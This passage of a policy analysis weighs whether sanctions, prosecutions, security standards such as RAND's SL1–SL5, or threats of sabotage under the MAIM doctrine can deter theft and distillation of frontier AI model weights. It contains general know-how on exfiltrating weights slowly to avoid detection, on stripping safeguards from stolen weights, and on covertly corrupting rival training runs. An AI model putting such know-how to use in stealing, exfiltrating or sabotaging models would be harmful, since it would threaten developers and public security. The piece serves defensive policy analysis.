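Officials try to limit these costs by choosing their targets carefully. Commerce's November listings, for example, included a reported Alibaba subsidiary but not Alibaba itself. China likewise often lists an American company's defence subsidiary so that it can keep buying civilian products from the rest of the group.

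Just Security proposes punishing distillation in stages, starting by putting the responsible laboratories on the Entity List and building up to a dedicated sanctions programme. This would leave other Chinese models available to American startups, give Beijing less to retaliate against at each stage, and allow Washington to threaten further penalties if the laboratories carried on.

Squire Patton Boggs agrees that lists let the two governments put pressure on each other without a wider break in relations, but warns that each restrained response makes the next one easier. The lists could then become routine and cover a growing number of ordinary companies.

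A narrower penalty can still deter if the government is much more willing to use it. In the invented example, a $1.2bn penalty was enough to deter the thief when the government responded to half of the thefts it attributed. A narrower penalty of $200m, imposed equally often, would have an expected cost of only $80m, and the thief would go ahead.

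## Whether penalties can match the value of a frontier model

The worked example of a thief's decision assumed a stolen model was worth $1bn. Published figures for real models mostly start lower, but they leave out much of what a government might want a model for.

### What a stolen model is worth

A thief saves at least the cost of training the model. RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) cites estimates of $78m for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200m for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the saving for a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, plus months of work by a world-class team. Such figures usually cover one successful training run and leave out the failed experiments before it.

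In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee guesses that a government might pay $100m or more for stolen weights, but gives reasons to doubt that guess. A thief would struggle to sell access to the model, because its developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights are also worth less if anyone can download a free model that is only a few months behind.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that Chinese models had tended to be about six months behind the leading American ones. A Chinese laboratory that stole a newly released American model would therefore gain about that much time. Lohn thinks that this gain matters less to Chinese companies than Americans assume, because Chinese developers want to reach the most users with a cheap model that is good enough, while American developers want the most capable model at any cost.

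A ministry may value the same six months more highly, especially for hacking. Lohn's example was Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, so China could learn what the model could do only by stealing it. Anthropic has since released Fable, a public model of the same class, which weakens that reason for theft. But Fable has safeguards, and someone who holds a model's weights can train its safeguards away. Lohn also warned that American AI companies hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws. An intruder who reached one of those lists could use the flaws immediately, without stealing a model.

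Unreleased models are probably worth the most. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* predicts that China will want them for military and cyber operations, and notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes its developer's research five times faster. A laboratory that stole it could, in principle, do ten months of research in two if it had enough chips to run the model.

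Nobody seems to have put a credible price on these military and research benefits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a clue. It designs its defences for an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1bn. To justify spending the full $1bn on a theft with an even chance of success, a government would have to value the model at $2bn or more. However, the budget describes what a developer should prepare for, and is not evidence that any government has spent that much.

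The table applies the odds from the earlier example to several possible values of the model. The attempt costs $20m and succeeds half the time, and the thief faces an 8% chance of punishment.

| Value to the thief | Basis | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | Banerjee's lowest guess at a sale price | $375m |
| $200m | Approximate training cost of Gemini Ultra | $1bn |
| $1bn | Invented, from the earlier example | $6bn |
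| $5bn | Invented, for a model that speeds up research | $31bn |

### What makes weights hard to protect by threat

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do. Stolen chip designs are less useful on their own because, as Toner points out, the thief also needs a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates most of those. Sanctions could stop Fujian Jinhua because it still had a plant to finish. A thief with stolen weights needs only suitable chips and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

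The victim of a theft cannot get the model back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. One was a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023.

The victim may also never notice the theft. SecurityWeek observes that an advanced attacker can enter, copy the weights and leave without altering the original file. RAND reports that most state-backed intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. If developers missed three out of four weight thefts, the thief's chance of punishment would fall from 8% to 2%, and the thief would have to face a loss of $24bn to be deterred from stealing a $1bn model.

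The size of a leading model's weights makes them harder to steal secretly. Toner estimates that they take up several terabytes. Copying three terabytes at ten megabytes a second would take about three and a half days, and a careful security team might notice the traffic. At a hundredth of that speed, the traffic would be easier to hide, but the copying would take almost a year.

A developer might recognise its model after it is stolen. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, so that the developer can test any suspicious model that appears online. This could catch a company that sells access to a stolen model, but not a ministry that runs it only on its own computers.

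Finally, penalties arrive slowly compared with how quickly weights lose value. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports that Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The sanctions on Linwei Ding's company came almost three and a half years after the last upload he was charged over, long enough for about seven releases at that pace.

This rapid ageing also helps the defender a little. A state that wants to keep up has to steal again every few months and risks discovery each time. Banerjee adds that a developer would tighten its security after a known theft, so an attacker might get only one chance.

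### Which thieves the existing penalties could deter

The heaviest penalties so far have fallen on very different parties.

| Possible thief or backer | Heavy penalty already imposed | Likely deterrent effect |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | More than 15 years in prison for Dongfan Chung, but less than one for Ding | Strong for many people within reach of arrest |
| A start-up's investors | A freeze on MiraclePlus's American property and dealings | Strong if they have American money or partners |
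| A company that depends on foreign technology | Fujian Jinhua's loss of the machines for its $5.6bn plant | Strong if the company expects the same treatment |
| A ministry | A 20-year sentence for one officer, Yanjun Xu, which a prisoner exchange cut short | Weak |

Investors are probably the easiest to deter because they gain little from any one theft. Suppose a fund expects to make $1m from a start-up with suspicious technology, and American sanctions would cost it $100m. A 2% chance of sanctions has an expected cost of $2m, so the fund should not invest. It can also easily put its money into another start-up.

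Jinhua's case gives a rough upper limit on the expected penalty for a company. An 8% chance of losing a $5.6bn plant has an expected cost of $448m. With the other odds unchanged, that would deter the theft of a model worth up to about $940m, which is more than most published training costs. The calculation overstates the deterrent effect of sanctions, since Jinhua did not lose the plant's whole value and few managers would put their chance of a similar listing as high as 8%.

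A ministry can absorb all of these penalties because it can replace an officer, a contractor or a sanctioned company. Its operating cost may be even lower than the estimated $20m. RAND explains that states reuse their hacking tools and networks of access, so each further operation costs far less than the whole programme.

### What safeguards achieved in 2026

Z.AI, one of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model about a quarter of the planned size. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

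OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards also slowed Moonshot's work, according to a person familiar with the company cited by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Moonshot had told Chinese media in July that K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture, not from distillation.

This evidence comes from anonymous sources, and a model with about three trillion parameters can be delayed for many reasons. It is still better than the evidence that punishment deters. No comparable report describes a laboratory that slowed down because it was named or threatened with sanctions, and the distillation Anthropic recorded grew after Anthropic named the companies.

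Moonshot responded to the safeguards by starting to distil Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become good enough to be attractive substitutes. One developer's defences can therefore shift distillation to another developer's models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that copied abilities also spread, because other Chinese developers can distil the model that first copied them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs.

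In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that even a complete end to distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Toner expects many of the tighter safeguards to flag customers' legitimate use by mistake.

The November rule on overseas computing is another form of denial. Chinese companies now need a licence to use computing power abroad beyond the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and existing users have 90 days to apply. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. 陳 writes that it has reportedly cancelled a $150m deal for newer Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

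If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could double, which might delay its next model, Kimi K4, until mid-2027. The company is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed because it has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

The computing rule would do less to stop a ministry from using stolen weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 40 of them could hold a three-terabyte model, and a few more would provide working space. Serving millions of customers takes many times that number, but a team of hackers could share a few copies and stay well below the limit.

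### Five levels of security

Safeguards against distillation protect a model's answers. RAND's study defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based on which attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, and outside security reviews |
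| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | An isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the last two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer.

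Thiergart and colleagues lead a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so a thief would struggle to remove the weights even if every other defence failed. If the limit made copying take a year, the thief would end up with a year-old model.

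The standard would also make ordinary work harder. Staff would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Today's AI chips lack some of the protections the standard requires, and chipmakers need years to add them. The task force is unsure whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

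A model that serves the public has to receive requests over the internet, so it cannot run on a fully isolated network. RAND says developers need more research before they can offer such models at SL5. For now, the strictest protection suits unreleased models that a company uses for its own research, which are also the models a state would gain most from stealing.

Developers may not pay for this protection themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that each additional layer costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. The paper suggests that the government share the costs, guarantee purchases or build shared facilities. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly want the government to treat the laboratories' security as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. Lohn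 argues that Congress should demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before it helps them with energy, water and building permits.

### Whether punishment still matters behind good security

The argument for relying on security alone is that it already stops the thieves whom penalties would deter. A developer at SL4 should be able to keep out criminals, rival companies and most insiders. The remaining attackers work for the most capable governments, which have the least to fear from a prosecution or an asset freeze. Punishing them also harms the defending country's trade and diplomatic relations, which security measures do not.

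However, good security reduces the penalty needed to deter theft. In the earlier example, much better security cut the necessary loss to $375m, an amount governments could realistically impose on a large company. Stricter monitoring also makes attribution easier by giving investigators better records of who accessed the weights. Access controls can't stop an authorised employee who decides to help a thief, but the prospect of prison may.

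These gains can disappear if models become more valuable. A 5% chance of stealing a $10bn model has the same expected gain as a 50% chance of stealing a $1bn model, so the necessary penalty returns to $6bn. If better security also raised the cost of an attempt to $500m, the theft would be unprofitable even without punishment. That would be hard to achieve against a state that already owns most of the tools it needs.

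Punishment is therefore worth keeping for insiders, investors and companies, because penalties that governments have already used can deter them. Another prosecution or company blacklisting would do very little more to deter an intelligence agency that wants an unreleased model, and the money and political effort would be better spent on securing the model.

### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much stronger threat than sanctions, though it is meant mainly to deter states from trying to dominate the world through AI, not from stealing the technology. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. Their methods could range from secretly degrading a training run to physically damaging a data centre. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the nuclear doctrine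 of mutual assured destruction.

A government could extend this threat to theft by promising to sabotage any laboratory that used stolen weights. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, wants the United States to "go on offense" to deter Chinese theft, though this need not mean attacking data centres. Unlike most sanctions, sabotage would deprive a ministry of something it wants, a working AI programme.

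*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the original threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China can carry it out without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews this debate using the case of China threatening the United States. He estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one person's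 guesses, but they show how a threat can become doubtful when several things have to go right for it to work.

One of Delaney's main concerns is that AI development has no clear red line. A country can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, without taking a step that obviously justifies an attack. He also describes the opposing view that uncertainty can deter, and that a rival could start with small cyberattacks to show what it won't tolerate.

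Theft offers a clearer line, since someone either copied the weights or did not. But in other respects the threat of attack is less credible against theft. A state might risk war to keep its independence, but after a theft the developer still has its model and its country has lost only some of its lead. If investigators misidentified the thief, an attack could also hit the wrong laboratory, which would be far harder to put right than a mistaken sanction.

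Sabotage would also come too late to undo the theft. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses an earlier proposal to enforce a moratorium on advanced AI, by bombing rogue data centres if necessary. That proposal assumes that other countries can detect and interrupt dangerous progress before anyone finishes a superhuman system. A stolen model is already finished, and the thief can store copies in several places. Destroying one data centre would delay the thief, who could then run another copy wherever enough chips were available.

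Covert cyberattacks are the most believable version of the threat because, as Delaney notes, states already carry them out routinely. An American agency could corrupt a training run built on stolen weights and avoid a public trade dispute. But the laboratory might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary technical failure and not learn that theft is punished. If it did recognise the sabotage as punishment, China could respond with cyberattacks on American data centres.

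Good security might make sabotage more likely. Delaney points out that a country that can still steal the leader's weights may never fall far enough behind to consider an attack. If SL5 prevented that theft, a frightened rival would have fewer alternatives to sabotage. He therefore lists forgoing SL5 as a possible policy for people who want rivals to restrain one another through MAIM, since weaker security would also let each side see what the other was building. But forgoing SL5 would leave foreign spies able to steal the most dangerous models. Delaney also suggests research into ways for rivals to verify limits on each other's AI development, which could provide some of the same reassurance without making the weights easier to steal.
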